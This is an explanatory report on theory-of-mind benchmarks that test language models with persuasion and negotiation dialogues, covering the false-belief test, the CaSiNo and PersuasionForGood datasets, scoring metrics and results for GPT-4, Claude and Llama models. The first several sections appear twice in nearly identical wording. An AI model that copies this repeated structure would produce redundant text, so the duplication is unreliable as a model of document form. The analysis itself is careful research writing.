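# Theory-of-mind benchmarks built on persuasion and negotiation dialogues

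## What do these benchmarks ask a language model to do?

A theory-of-mind benchmark is a set of test questions about what people want, believe and intend. Psychologists devised the first such tests for chimpanzees and young children, and computer scientists later adapted them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some of these benchmarks use conversations in which one person tries to persuade or negotiate with another. The model reads the conversation and answers questions about the two speakers, usually by choosing from a list of options.

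Take an invented example. Dana wants her friend Leo to come to a mountain hut this weekend. Leo says he was looking forward to two days at home. Dana tells him that the hut has two beds left and that they will be gone by tonight. Leo concedes that a hut beats a tent, but he has to be back by noon on Sunday. At this point one can ask a model:

- Desire: is Leo likely to go? (He was unlikely to after his first reply. Now he seems undecided.)
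- Belief: what does Dana think Leo's attitude to the trip is? (Presumably that he is considering it.)
- Intention: what is Dana trying to do when she mentions the last two beds? (Make the trip look scarce, and so worth grabbing.)
- What next: which move will Dana make now? (Offering to drive back early on Sunday would fit.)

In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask language models questions in much the same words. Leo never says outright that he is undecided, and Dana never says what she thinks of him, so a model has to infer both. For the question about Dana's next move, the answer key contains whatever she does next in the transcript, which need not be the only sensible move or the best one.

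### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. The name comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor with a problem, such as being locked in a cage or shivering beside a faulty heater. The chimpanzee then chose among photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. It consistently chose the solution, which Premack and Woodruff explained by saying that it understood what the actor was trying to do.

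The classic measure of theory of mind in people is the false-belief test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave autistic children a version now called the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Children answer correctly from about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994). Sally's belief has to be false because, if the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was. Leslie (2000) adds that the right prediction takes account of both Sally's belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it.

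Psychologists also count how many levels deep beliefs are nested. In the standard contrast, which Gross gives in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a first-order belief, while "I think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a second-order one. The belief question about Dana has this second-order nesting, since the model must work out what Dana thinks Leo thinks of the plan, though Leo's view is an attitude toward the plan rather than a belief about where something is.

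Such a belief can be false. In a sample dialogue from Yu and colleagues, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. In the third round, according to the answer key, Bob believes Alice is considering the tour, but she is not likely to go. A model that works out what Alice wants and assumes Bob knows it will give the wrong answer about his belief.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

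The questions are sorted into desire, belief and intention, following the belief-desire-intention model of action, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987). *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of bargaining dialogues, explains how the three differ. A desire moves a person to act but does not commit them to anything, and it can be fulfilled or unfulfilled but not correct or incorrect. A belief takes something to be true, so it can be mistaken. An intention comes from planning towards a goal, based on what the person wants and believes. For example, Leo can want both a quiet weekend and a weekend with Dana, but he cannot sensibly intend both.

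Both teams define "belief" narrowly. Chan and colleagues use it to mean what one negotiator thinks the other prefers, and Yu and colleagues use it to mean what one speaker thinks the other's attitude to the proposal is. Neither benchmark has a belief question about the hut, the weather or the Sunday traffic. This matters because the belief Dana most needs to change is Leo's belief that he might not get home in time. A model could correctly answer every question about what Dana thinks Leo's attitude is without identifying that worry.

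### Why persuasion and negotiation?

The correct answer to a Sally-Anne question depends on who saw what. Yu and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type test awareness of physical facts, such as where an object is, and barely test awareness of attitudes. They add that even the newer conversational tests mostly have characters on an equal footing who exchange information. Chan and colleagues worry that stories built from templates contain regularities a model can exploit without reasoning about anybody's mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can predict where Sally will look by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to her.

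Persuasion and bargaining dialogues lack some of these simplifications. The two sides want different things, so a reader cannot assume that everyone has the same wishes. People also change their minds during the conversation, as Leo did over two replies, so an answer that was right in one round may be wrong in the next. The model therefore has to do mental-state tracking, which means updating its estimate of each person turn by turn. Each speaker also acts on beliefs about the other. For example, Dana's remark about the last two beds makes sense only if she thinks Leo can be hurried.

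*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negotiation, in which both sides look for an agreement, from persuasion, in which one person tries to change one particular person's attitude or decision. This difference matters for the questions because both people in a bargaining dialogue have preferences to uncover, while in a persuasion dialogue the persuader's goal usually stays fixed and most of the change is in the mind of the persuadee, the person being persuaded.

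### Where the conversations come from

Three collections of dialogues recur in this field. Their authors gathered them for other purposes, mostly to build systems that persuade or negotiate.

PersuasionForGood is the oldest. Wang and colleagues paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders got tips on strategy, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. The study collected 1,017 dialogues from 1,285 participants. Everyone filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style before talking, and both people privately entered how much they would donate afterwards. 54% of persuadees and 42% of persuaders gave something. For 300 of the dialogues, research assistants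 also labelled each of the persuader's sentences using ten strategies, such as emotional appeals and "foot-in-the-door", which means asking for a little first and more later. Three of the ten are kinds of question, such as asking whether the persuadee has children. I think the private donation is the most useful part of the record, because people do say yes out of politeness.

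## What do these benchmarks ask a language model to do?

A theory-of-mind benchmark is a set of questions about what people want, believe and intend. Psychologists devised the first such tests for chimpanzees and young children, and computer scientists later adapted them for large language models. One family of these benchmarks uses conversations in which one person tries to persuade or bargain with another. The model reads the conversation and answers questions about the two speakers, usually by choosing from a list of options.

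Take an invented example. Dana wants her friend Leo to come to a mountain hut this weekend. Leo says he was looking forward to two days at home. Dana tells him that the hut has two beds left and that they will be gone by tonight. Leo concedes that a hut beats a tent, but he has to be back by noon on Sunday. At this point one can ask a model:

- Desire: is Leo likely to go? (After his first reply, no. Now he seems undecided.)
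- Belief: what does Dana think Leo's attitude to the trip is? (Presumably that he is considering it.)
- Intention: what is Dana trying to do when she mentions the last two beds? (Make the trip look scarce, and so worth grabbing.)
- What next: which move will Dana make now? (Offering to drive back early on Sunday would fit.)

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asks language models questions in much the same words. Leo never says outright that he is undecided, and Dana never says what she thinks of him, so a model has to infer both. For the question about Dana's next move, the answer key contains whatever she does next in the transcript, which may not be the only sensible move or the best one.

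### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor facing a problem, such as being stuck in a locked cage or shivering beside a faulty heater. The chimpanzee then chose among photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. It consistently chose the solution, and Premack and Woodruff proposed that it understood what the actor was trying to do.

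For people, the classic measure is the false-belief test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave autistic children a version now called the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Children answer correctly from about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994). The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was, without considering what Sally believes. Leslie (2000) adds that the correct prediction takes account of both Sally's belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it.

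Psychologists also count how deeply beliefs are nested. Gross gives the standard contrast in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*. "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a first-order belief, while "I think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a second-order one. The belief question about Dana has the same nesting as the second example, since the model must work out what Dana thinks Leo thinks of the plan, although Leo's view is an attitude toward the plan rather than a belief about where something is.

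One speaker's belief about the other can be wrong. In a sample dialogue from Yu and colleagues, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. The answer key for the third round says that Bob believes Alice is considering the tour, but that Alice is not likely to go. A model that works out what Alice wants and assumes Bob knows it will give the wrong answer about Bob's belief.

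### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Sorting questions into desire, belief and intention follows the belief-desire-intention model, an account of action that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987). *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng et al., 2024), a benchmark of bargaining dialogues, explains how the three differ. A desire moves a person to act but does not commit them to anything, and it can be fulfilled or unfulfilled but not right or wrong. A belief is something a person takes to be true, so it can be mistaken. An intention results from planning towards a goal, based on what the person wants and believes. Leo can want both a quiet weekend at home and a weekend in the hut with Dana, but he cannot sensibly intend both.

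Both teams then give the word "belief" a much narrower meaning. For Chan and colleagues, it means what one negotiator thinks the other prefers, and for Yu and colleagues, it means what one speaker thinks the other's attitude to the proposal is. Neither benchmark has a belief question about the hut, the weather or the Sunday traffic. This restriction matters because what Dana most needs to change may be Leo's belief that he won't get home in time, and a model could answer every question about Dana's view of Leo without identifying that belief.

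### Why persuasion and negotiation?

The answer to a Sally-Anne question depends on who saw what. Yu and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type test awareness of physical facts, such as where an object is, and miss the attitudes that matter in social life. They add that even conversational tests often have characters of equal standing who exchange information. Chan and colleagues worry that stories written from templates contain regularities a model can exploit without reasoning about anybody's mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a model can answer the classic question correctly by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally.

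Persuasion and bargaining make this harder. The two sides want different things, so the model cannot assume they share the same wishes. People also change their minds during the conversation, as Leo did over two replies, so an answer that was right in one round may be wrong in the next. The model therefore has to update its estimate of each person's mental state turn by turn, which is called mental-state tracking. Each speaker also acts on beliefs about the other. Dana's remark about the last two beds makes sense only if she thinks a deadline will persuade Leo.

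*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negotiators, who look for an agreement between both sides, from persuaders, who try to change one particular person's attitude or decision. This difference matters for the questions because both people in a bargaining dialogue have preferences to uncover, while in a persuasion dialogue the persuader's goal usually stays fixed and most of the change is in the mind of the person being persuaded (the persuadee).

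### Where the conversations come from

Research in this field repeatedly uses three collections of dialogues, the oldest of which is PersuasionForGood. To build it, Wang and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders got tips on strategy, while the persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. The collection contains 1,017 dialogues from 1,285 participants.

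Before talking, participants filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style. Afterwards, both people privately typed in how much they would donate; 54% of the persuadees and 42% of the persuaders gave something. For 300 of the dialogues, research assistants also labelled the persuader's sentences with ten strategies, ranging from emotional appeals to "foot-in-the-door", which means asking for a little first and more later. Three of the ten are types of question, such as asking whether the persuadee has children. The private donation is probably the most useful part of the record, because some people agree out of politeness and then give nothing.

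For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) also recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, and collected 1,030 negotiations between 846 people. In each, two campsite neighbours divide nine packages, three each of food, water and firewood. The researchers gave each participant a random order of priority. A package of the top item earns 5 points, the next 4 and the last 3, with a small cash bonus per point. Participants then made up their own reasons for their priorities. The researchers wanted these reasons because most of the talk in an earlier game about books, balls and hats had shrunk to bare offers, since people had little to say about why they needed those items. Chawla and colleagues recorded each participant's personality, points, satisfaction with the deal and liking for the opponent, and three experts labelled the strategies in 396 of the dialogues.

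One of the sample dialogues shows why assigned priorities are useful for testing. The first speaker wants water most and firewood least, while the second has been assigned the order food, firewood, water. The second speaker opens by asking for firewood "to start off with" and explains that their group likes big fires, so the first speaker could reasonably conclude that firewood is the second's top priority. The second speaker only later offers to give up all the water for all the food. They settle on three waters and one food for the first speaker, worth 19 points, and three firewoods and two foods for the second, worth 22. Their total of 41 is one point below the maximum of 42 for any split of the nine packages. They reached this deal by working out each other's priorities, and because the researchers assigned those priorities, an outsider can check whether each speaker judged the other's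 correctly.

Jin and colleagues published DailyPersuasion in 2024. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote its dialogues in a multi-stage workflow, with an explicit strategy and some reasoning for each turn, so the strategy labels needed no separate annotation. According to *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), the dataset covers 13,000 scenarios in 35 domains, with about six dialogues per scenario, or nearly 80,000 in total. The dialogues average five rounds. The collection is far larger and more varied than the other two, but none of its dialogues record a real person changing their mind.

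*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) contrasts the two persuasion collections. DailyPersuasion dialogues start with the persuasion itself, and the persuadee's last reply makes the outcome clear, whereas people in PersuasionForGood begin with small talk, work up to the request gradually and finish with goodbyes. Yu and colleagues also describe the DailyPersuasion persuadee as wanting something else at first, then agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it. A test-taker who has noticed that pattern can make a decent guess at the ending without reading the conversation.

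### How to read the scores

A score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would produce. In PersuasiveToM, the chance level ranges from about 17% on questions with six options to 50% on yes-or-no questions. A score of 60% is therefore about half of the way from guessing to a perfect score on six-option questions, but only one fifth of the way on yes-or-no questions. The difficulty also depends on the distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. For belief questions, Yu and colleagues draw one distractor each from lists of positive, neutral and negative attitudes, after removing words too close to the right answer. They also shuffle the options so that always answering "A" scores no better than guessing, but a model can still beat chance by always choosing the same content if that content is right most of the time.

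Exact match counts an answer as correct only if all its parts are right. Chan and colleagues use it for preferences, where a model must name a negotiator's top, middle and bottom item, or say "not given" for any the conversation hasn't revealed. There are 34 possible answers if no item appears twice, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

For intentions exact match would be too harsh, since one remark can serve several purposes at once. Here Chan and colleagues use F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the right labels that the model found):

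$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a remark has two intentions and the model lists four, including both correct ones. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. Across a whole dataset, micro F1 pools all the labels before calculating, so common intentions affect it most. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual intentions, so a rare intention counts as much as a common one. In the CaSiNo labels, small talk appears 1,054 times and belittling the partner's needs only 131 times. A model that never recognises the belittling will have only a slightly lower micro F1, but its macro F1 can be at most 8/9, because it scores zero on one of the nine intentions.

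Two stricter measures require several answers to be right together. The "All" score of Chan and colleagues requires the desire, belief and intention answers to be right for the same piece of conversation. The consistency score is the share of whole dialogues in which the model answers every question of a given kind correctly. With five questions per dialogue and independent errors, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly has a consistency score of 59%, and one that answers 70% correctly has a score of 17%. A low consistency score is therefore not by itself a sign that a model fails to track a conversation. It has to be compared with the score that the model's ordinary error rate would produce.

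All of this assumes that the answer key is right, and for that the researchers rely on agreement between annotators. Fleiss's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs who agree, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 90% of pairs agree and two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.8. If one label covers 90% of the cases, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44, because two people who nearly always say "yes" will mostly agree whatever they read.

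Chan and colleagues report good agreement on their desire and belief labels, with a kappa of 0.79. Their intention labels are less reliable. They took these from the strategy labels in CaSiNo, where Chawla and colleagues had measured agreement on ten dialogues with a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.89 for one strategy but only 0.42 each for empathy and coordination, and Chawla and colleagues left those two out of their own analysis.

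### Watching a conversation and taking part in one

In every example so far, the model answers questions about Dana's attempt at persuasion but takes no part in the conversation. Moore and colleagues call such tests "spectatorial", and this report calls them spectator tests. In an interactive test, the model is one of the speakers, and its score depends on what it achieves, such as getting Leo to come to the hut. NegotiationToM and PersuasiveToM are both spectator tests, and both teams list this among the limitations of their work.

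Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, think it matters a lot whether a model takes part in an interaction or only observes it. A spectator can predict behaviour from a learned association, without understanding how beliefs and desires cause it. They argue that people use theory of mind mainly in interactions they are part of, and for more than prediction. Above all, people use it for what the paper calls planning theory of mind, which means finding out what someone knows and wants and using that to plan how to change their beliefs or choices.

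A spectator test, in which the model only reads a dialogue, can't show whether the model would find out what the other person cares about. Someone who hopes to talk a friend into a vegan diet would benefit from knowing whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends hours cooking, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. The persuaders in PersuasionForGood asked questions of this kind, but a model that reads the transcript gets the answers without having to think of the questions.

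Interactive tests have problems too. Each conversation develops differently, so two models no longer face the same test. More seriously, a persuader can win without considering the listener, by using memorized arguments, stock rhetorical techniques or a few facts the listener had not heard. For this reason, Moore and colleagues hold that persuasion success (the share of attempts after which the listener chooses what the persuader wanted) is poor evidence of theory of mind unless the experimenter meets two conditions. The experimenter must control what the persuader knows about the listener, and must vary the listeners enough that no single pitch works on all of them.

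## Can a model follow what two negotiators want and believe?

Chan and colleagues built NegotiationToM from the 395 campsite negotiations in CaSiNo that have strategy labels. From each negotiation, they made a separate conversation ending after each round, which is one remark from each side, for a total of 2,380 conversations. The same negotiation therefore appears about six times, one round longer each time. A model reads each conversation from the beginning and answers questions about both campers.

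The desire and belief questions each have three parts, for the high, medium and low preference, and for each part the model chooses from food, water, firewood and "not given". For the intention question, the model labels a single remark with one or more of nine intentions, such as building rapport or finding out what the opponent prefers. Each of the 4,618 remarks has one question of each kind, for a total of about 13,800.

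Five graduate students wrote the answer key for desires and beliefs by reading the shortened dialogues and ranking what each camper seemed to want. Chan and colleagues checked their work on the first 100 rounds and explained their typical mistakes. The overall kappa was 0.79, with the highest agreement on the top preference (0.83 for desires, 0.85 for beliefs) and the lowest on the middle one (0.72 and 0.74). This is plausible, since people tend to say what they need most and what they can spare, so the reader has to infer the middle preference.

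Chan and colleagues turned the CaSiNo strategy labels into intentions. For example, "undervalue partner" became an intention to undermine the opponent's requirements. They also merged the labels for a negotiator's own needs and for companions' needs, which reduced ten labels to nine.

Chan and colleagues score every answer about desire against a camper's local desire, which is the order of priorities the conversation has revealed so far. They call the camper's assigned priorities the global desire and don't ask about them. In an opening round, all three correct answers may be "not given", even though the camper has a definite order in mind.

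### A belief that changes in round four

In Chan and colleagues' sample negotiation, two campers spend the first two rounds asking each other what they need and reveal almost nothing. In round three, the first camper says their group cares more about food than firewood because the forest is so near. The second replies that they really need food too and don't care much about water, and proposes to take all three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water.

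The first camper refuses in round four. They could part with two packages of food, but would want two of water and all the firewood in return. The second camper then asks for three firewood, one food and one water, and adds that someone so close to the forest won't need firewood. The answer key looks like this, with each order running from high to low:

| After round | First camper's desire | Second camper's belief about the first | Second camper's desire | First camper's belief about the second |
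|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| 3 | food, water, firewood | food, water, firewood | food, firewood, water | food, firewood, water |
| 4 | food, water, firewood | food, water, firewood | firewood, food, water | firewood, food, water |

The second camper's top item changes in round four. They had already asked for all the firewood, but now they give up a package of food and keep the firewood, which suggests that firewood matters more to them. A model that relied on their statement about really needing food would still put food first.

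The table also shows that each camper's belief matches the other's desire in every round. The definitions lead us to expect this, because the desires in the key are the ones the campers have revealed in conversation, and a camper who listens will believe exactly those. A model can then answer the belief question by working out what the other camper prefers, without considering who believes what. The example contains no false belief like Sally's about the marble. If a camper's words suggest the wrong priority, as when the CaSiNo participant who most wanted food opened by asking for firewood, the key would presumably list the misleading priority as that camper's desire.

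Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The first camper demands all the firewood in round four, but the labels still rank firewood as that camper's lowest priority, presumably because the annotators read the demand as a bargaining move. The second camper's comment about the nearby forest is labelled "no clear intention", although it looks like an attempt to talk down the other side's needs, which is one of the nine options. A model that chose that option would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

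### How the models of 2023 did

Chan and colleagues tested six models, all released in 2023 and since superseded. The scores below are percentages obtained with chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason in writing before it answers. The last column is the consistency score for desires.

| | Desire | Belief | Intention (micro F1) | All three right | Whole dialogues, desire |
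|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 63.3 | 58.2 | 34.9 | 2.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50.1 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Claude 1.3 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 30.3 | 24.2 | 30.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT (0613) | 28.5 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 16.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| People | 91.1 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 43.8 | 75.4 |

GPT-4 identified much of what the campers revealed. It scored 62.8% on desires without written reasoning, while a random guess at all three ranks is right only about 3% of the time. Written reasoning hardly helped GPT-4, but it raised Claude 1.3's score from 26.3% to 44.6%. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped less, and they lowered GPT-4's belief score from 57.6% to 52.1%.

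People scored exactly the same on desires and beliefs, which fits the suspicion that the two answer keys are nearly identical. If they are, GPT-4's five-point drop on beliefs is mostly due to the more convoluted question.

The human score may overstate how well one person does, because it comes from the majority vote of three computer science students. If each student were right 82% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 91% of the time. Chan and colleagues describe no such vote for the models. The gap between GPT-4 and one typical student may therefore be closer to 20 points than to 28, which is still large.

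The best model scores 3.7% in the "all three right" column, against 43.8% for people. Most of the difficulty there comes from the intention question, where missing one intention or adding one is enough to fail. GPT-4's error rates for desire and belief add up to 79%, so it must have had both right in at least 21% of cases. It got all three right in 2.8% of cases, so it matched the full set of intentions in at most about one in eight of the cases where it had desire and belief right. By the same reasoning, people matched the intentions in only about half of theirs.

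Chan and colleagues found that the models usually failed by picking too many intentions, and that the two Llama models sometimes repeated the question instead of answering it. The models did fairly well at recognising when someone was building rapport or describing a need, with the best F1 scores just above 61%. No model scored above 17.3% at recognising attempts to undermine the other side's requirements. The remark about the forest seemed to belong to this category, so the low scores may be partly due to the labels.

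The models may also have seen CaSiNo in training. Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the openings of 100 dialogues and asked for the next lines as they appear in the dataset. None of the continuations matched. In one, ChatGPT had a camper turn down hiking equipment, which isn't part of the game. The result makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but training on the dialogues could still have helped in a less direct way.

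### Whole conversations

GPT-4 answered every desire question correctly in 70 of the 395 dialogues, while people managed 298. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can't yet track how mental states change during a conversation. Whether it is depends on what GPT-4's ordinary error rate would produce. The average dialogue has six rounds, and if each round were an independent attempt with a 63.3% chance of success, the share of perfect dialogues would be

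$$0.633^6 \approx 0.064$$

or about 6%. The actual figure is almost three times as high. For beliefs, the same calculation gives 4%, against an actual score of 14.2%. People also beat their independent rate, with 75% instead of 57%.

Part of the surplus comes from differences in length, because short dialogues are easier to get entirely right. If half the dialogues had four rounds and the other half eight, independent errors would leave 9% of dialogues entirely correct instead of 6%. But each round has a desire question about each camper. If the score requires both answers to be right, a perfect dialogue takes about twelve correct answers, and the rate expected with independent errors falls to 0.4%.

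GPT-4 gets some negotiations right from start to finish and makes several mistakes in others. One obvious reason is that some campers state their priorities plainly, while others only hint at them. Another is that once a camper has made their priorities clear, the right answer often stays the same in later rounds, so a model that has understood them will tend to keep answering correctly, and one that has misunderstood them will tend to repeat the mistake.

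The low consistency score is therefore weak evidence of particular trouble with change, because a model that was equally bad at every round could easily score lower. A more direct test would compare rounds where the answer key changes with rounds where it stays the same. If GPT-4 did much worse just after a change, as in round four of the sample negotiation, that would show a failure to track mental states.

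### The same question in three wordings

For the main results, Chan and colleagues put three multiple-choice questions in one prompt, about the high, medium and low preferences. They also tried two other forms without chain-of-thought prompting. In the individual form, each question had its own prompt. In the ranking form, the model chose among 22 numbered codes for complete rankings, such as "A,C,D", where A stands for "not given", C for food and D for firewood.

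| Form of the question | GPT-4, desire | GPT-4, belief | ChatGPT, desire | ChatGPT, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 20.1 | 16.8 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Individual | 40.0 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Combined | 62.8 | 57.6 | 18.6 | 13.0 |

The dialogues and the answer key were the same throughout, so the 43-point difference in GPT-4's desire score comes from the form of the question alone. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and people. ChatGPT scored 2.9% on the ranking form, below the 4.5% expected from picking one of the 22 codes at random, which suggests that it had trouble with the codes themselves. The belief version of that prompt was also confusing, because the question was about the high preference only, while every option was a full ranking.

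In the individual form, GPT-4 sometimes answered that a camper's top item was water and the bottom one food, but that the middle one was "not given", although only firewood was left. Chan and colleagues describe this as a failure to combine deduction with reasoning about minds. It could equally result from asking the questions separately, since a model without access to its other two answers has less to deduce from. In the combined form, it can fill the last place by elimination.

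GPT-4 got the campers' preferences right in a fifth of cases on the ranking form and in over three fifths on the combined form, so the low scores can't all be failures to understand the campers. The figure of 63% could well be too low for the same reason, since Chan and colleagues used the best of their three forms for the main results, but there may be a better one they didn't try.

### Guessing instead of answering "not given"

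Chan and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the models' responses by type of error. The most common mistake on desires and beliefs was to choose a wrong item and leave out the right answer. The models tended to name an item when the correct answer was "not given" because the conversation had not yet revealed a preference. Chain-of-thought prompting made such mistakes less frequent for most models, perhaps because a model that has to state its evidence is less likely to name an item without any.

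The benchmark therefore tests two different abilities. Early in a conversation, a model has to recognise that it doesn't know enough, and later it has to infer the right answer from hints and offers. In the sample negotiation, a program that always answered "not given" would be right in the first two of the four rounds without understanding the dialogue. A model that guessed from the start might be right only in the last two, and would get the same overall score. Splitting the results by whether the correct answer was "not given" would separate the two abilities.

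It's also debatable how bad an early guess is. Professional negotiators make guesses about the other side before it has said anything, and revise them later. The answer key treats each rank as either known or not, so a model that gives firewood a 60% chance of being a camper's top item must either answer as if that were known or give no answer.

### Do desires and beliefs help to explain a remark?

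Chan and colleagues also tested whether knowing what the campers want and believe helps a language model interpret their remarks. They asked each model to name the negotiation strategy behind a remark, first without and then with the annotators' desire and belief labels in the prompt.

All six models improved when given human labels of the negotiators' beliefs and desires. Claude 2.1 gained most, from 27.1% to 34.6% micro F1, while GPT-4 went from 26.3% to 32.7% and Llama 2 Chat 70B from 22.7% to 25.9%. The models had therefore either missed some of this information in the dialogue or not used it. The gains show what correct beliefs and desires would add. A model relying on its own answers, which for GPT-4 were wrong about 40% of the time, would probably gain less.

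An example from Chan and colleagues suggests how the labels may help. When one camper's preferences are all "not given", the other camper is likely to ask about them. A model could learn to answer "elicit preference" whenever preferences are missing, without reasoning about anybody's intentions. Adding shuffled or irrelevant labels as a control would show how much of the gain depends on what the labels say.

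The gains also look smaller next to the 37.5% Claude 2.1 scored on the main test's intention question, which uses almost the same categories in plainer words. It reached that score with neither belief labels nor written reasoning. How the prompt words the categories seems to matter at least as much as knowing what the campers want.

### Inferring the partner's real priorities

A second test on the same dialogues avoids several of these difficulties. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, gave language models 35 tasks from four collections of negotiations. For CaSiNo, they gave the model one camper's role and priorities, along with the dialogue, and asked it to name the partner's highest or lowest priority. The correct answer came from the priorities assigned to the partner, so it didn't depend on anyone's reading of the conversation, and "not given" was not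 an option.

GPT-4 (the 1106 preview version, from November 2023) correctly named the highest priority in 79.2% of cases and the lowest in 69.2%. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and 51.7%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 29.2% and 32.5%, and most of the smaller open models did little better.

These higher scores are closer to the 63% in NegotiationToM than they look. A model that gets both the highest and the lowest priority right has the whole order. If both questions covered the same dialogues, GPT-4 must have got the whole order right in 48% to 69% of them. That range includes its NegotiationToM score, although a random guess at one of six orders is right 17% of the time, compared with 3% when "not given" is possible. So even with a firmer answer key and a simpler question, a similar model misread the priorities of a substantial share of the campers.

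Kwon and colleagues also trained Flan-T5, a much smaller model, on examples of these tasks. It scored 71.7% on both questions, and neither score differed statistically significantly from GPT-4's. Flan-T5 apparently needed only a few hundred campsite negotiations to learn how people talk about food and firewood when they want them. That seems too little evidence to credit it with a general theory of mind, and the same caution should apply to GPT-4's score.

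Another result shows that some of the errors have little to do with understanding other minds. Before the dialogue began, GPT-4 could state its own highest and lowest priorities every time, since the prompt contained them. With part of the dialogue added, it got its highest priority right in 90% of cases and its lowest in only 75%, even though the prompt still contained both. It became worse at reporting its own priorities as it read more remarks, while becoming better at inferring its partner's. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent text. Whatever the cause, a model that loses track of which camper wants what will also make mistakes about its partner, and a benchmark would count those as failures to understand the partner.

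Feelings were harder to predict than priorities. Kwon and colleagues also asked the models to predict how the partner had rated their satisfaction with the deal and their liking for the other camper, with five options for each. GPT-4 was correct in 51.7% of cases for satisfaction and 30.8% for liking. In over half of the cases where the partner had liked the other camper a lot, it predicted a neutral or only slightly positive rating. People have good reason to tell someone they are bargaining with what they need, but they don't usually announce such feelings.

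### Later models

Researchers have also tested newer models on altered versions of NegotiationToM. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated part of it into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and tested ten models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, on it and two other theory-of-mind tests. The negotiation part has 8,790 questions across the five languages. The models understood all the languages well, but their performance on questions about mental states across the three tests varied by language. Since the translations have the same meaning, a model that had worked out what a camper wants should give the same answer in every language.

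*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tested two small open models on the English version. Llama 3 8B answered 39.8% of the desire questions correctly for one camper and 44.6% for the other, and Qwen2.5 7B got 37.8% and 38.8%. Both scored higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B with chain-of-thought prompting, a model about nine times their size, although the prompts differed. On questions about what one camper believes about the other, however, they scored only between 20% and 27%. If the answer keys for desires and beliefs are as similar as the sample negotiation suggests, these models can identify the campers' preferences much better than their belief answers show.

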